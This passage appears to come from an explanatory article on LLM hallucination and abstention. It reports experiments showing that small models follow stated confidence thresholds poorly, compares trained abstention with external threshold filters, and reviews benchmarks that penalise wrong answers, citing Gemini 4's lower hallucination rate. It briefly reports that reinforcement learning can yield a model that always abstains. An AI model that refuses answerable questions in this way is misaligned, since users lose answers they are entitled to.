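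Smaller models do worse at following a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The extra abstentions also lost correct answers, because the same models got between 35% and 61% of questions right when they had to answer.

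Poor self-knowledge only partly explains this. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a measure where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. An evaluator who saw only the 91% could easily have concluded that they were following the rule.

Training has had mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to stated thresholds, but it didn't follow new thresholds consistently. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test fixed in advance. Among earlier experiments that Moon reviews, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model given the penalty responded to it only weakly. Che and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains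 a model by rewarding its successes, can produce a model that always abstains.

A separate program can also apply the threshold, blocking any answer when the model's estimated chance of being right is below the required level. A stricter threshold then never lets more answers through, but the program still needs good estimates. When Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain". Mohamadi and colleagues also found that, at high penalties, models each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold.

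### Which tests now penalise wrong answers

Penalties have spread mostly through new tests, such as AA-Omniscience and Harvey LAB-AA, while the best-known older tests have kept their original scoring. Anthropic also reported a net score in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, deducts points for claims that outside sources refute and the agent's own research does not support. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points to these deductions and fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 and rose from fifth to first.

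Right-or-wrong scoring remains common even in new exams such as Humanity's Last Exam, where a refusal counts as a failure. The exam also reports a calibration error beside its accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always gave false answers with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

### What Gemini 4 adds to the argument

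Google's recent models are the best evidence that a developer can greatly reduce guessing. Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%. The benchmark results don't show how Google did it. Training that rewarded abstention could produce such a drop, as could a confidence threshold on the model's answers. The work by Yona and colleagues, two of whom are at Google Research, is a research proposal that predates Gemini 4, so it doesn't necessarily describe how Google trained the model.

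Part of the improvement may also depend on AA-Omniscience's instruction to abstain when unsure, since Moon's results show that such wording can strongly affect some models. Testers could check this by asking Gemini 4 the same questions without that instruction, as most users would.

Google evidently found it worthwhile to release a much more cautious model, Gemini 4, even though users may well prefer a chatbot that always has an answer. Artificial Analysis attributed part of Gemini 4's 23-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the firm's general index to lower hallucination. Tangermann, in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, reports the contrary view of Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that AI companies lack an economic incentive to fix hallucinations.

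In 2025, Kalai and colleagues wrote that the problem could "only be addressed" by changing the scoring of the dominant benchmarks. Google's rate fell before most of those benchmarks had changed, which suggests that their claim was too strong. Grading may still have mattered, since AA-Omniscience had been publicly penalising wrong answers for ten months when Gemini 4 Argon appeared.
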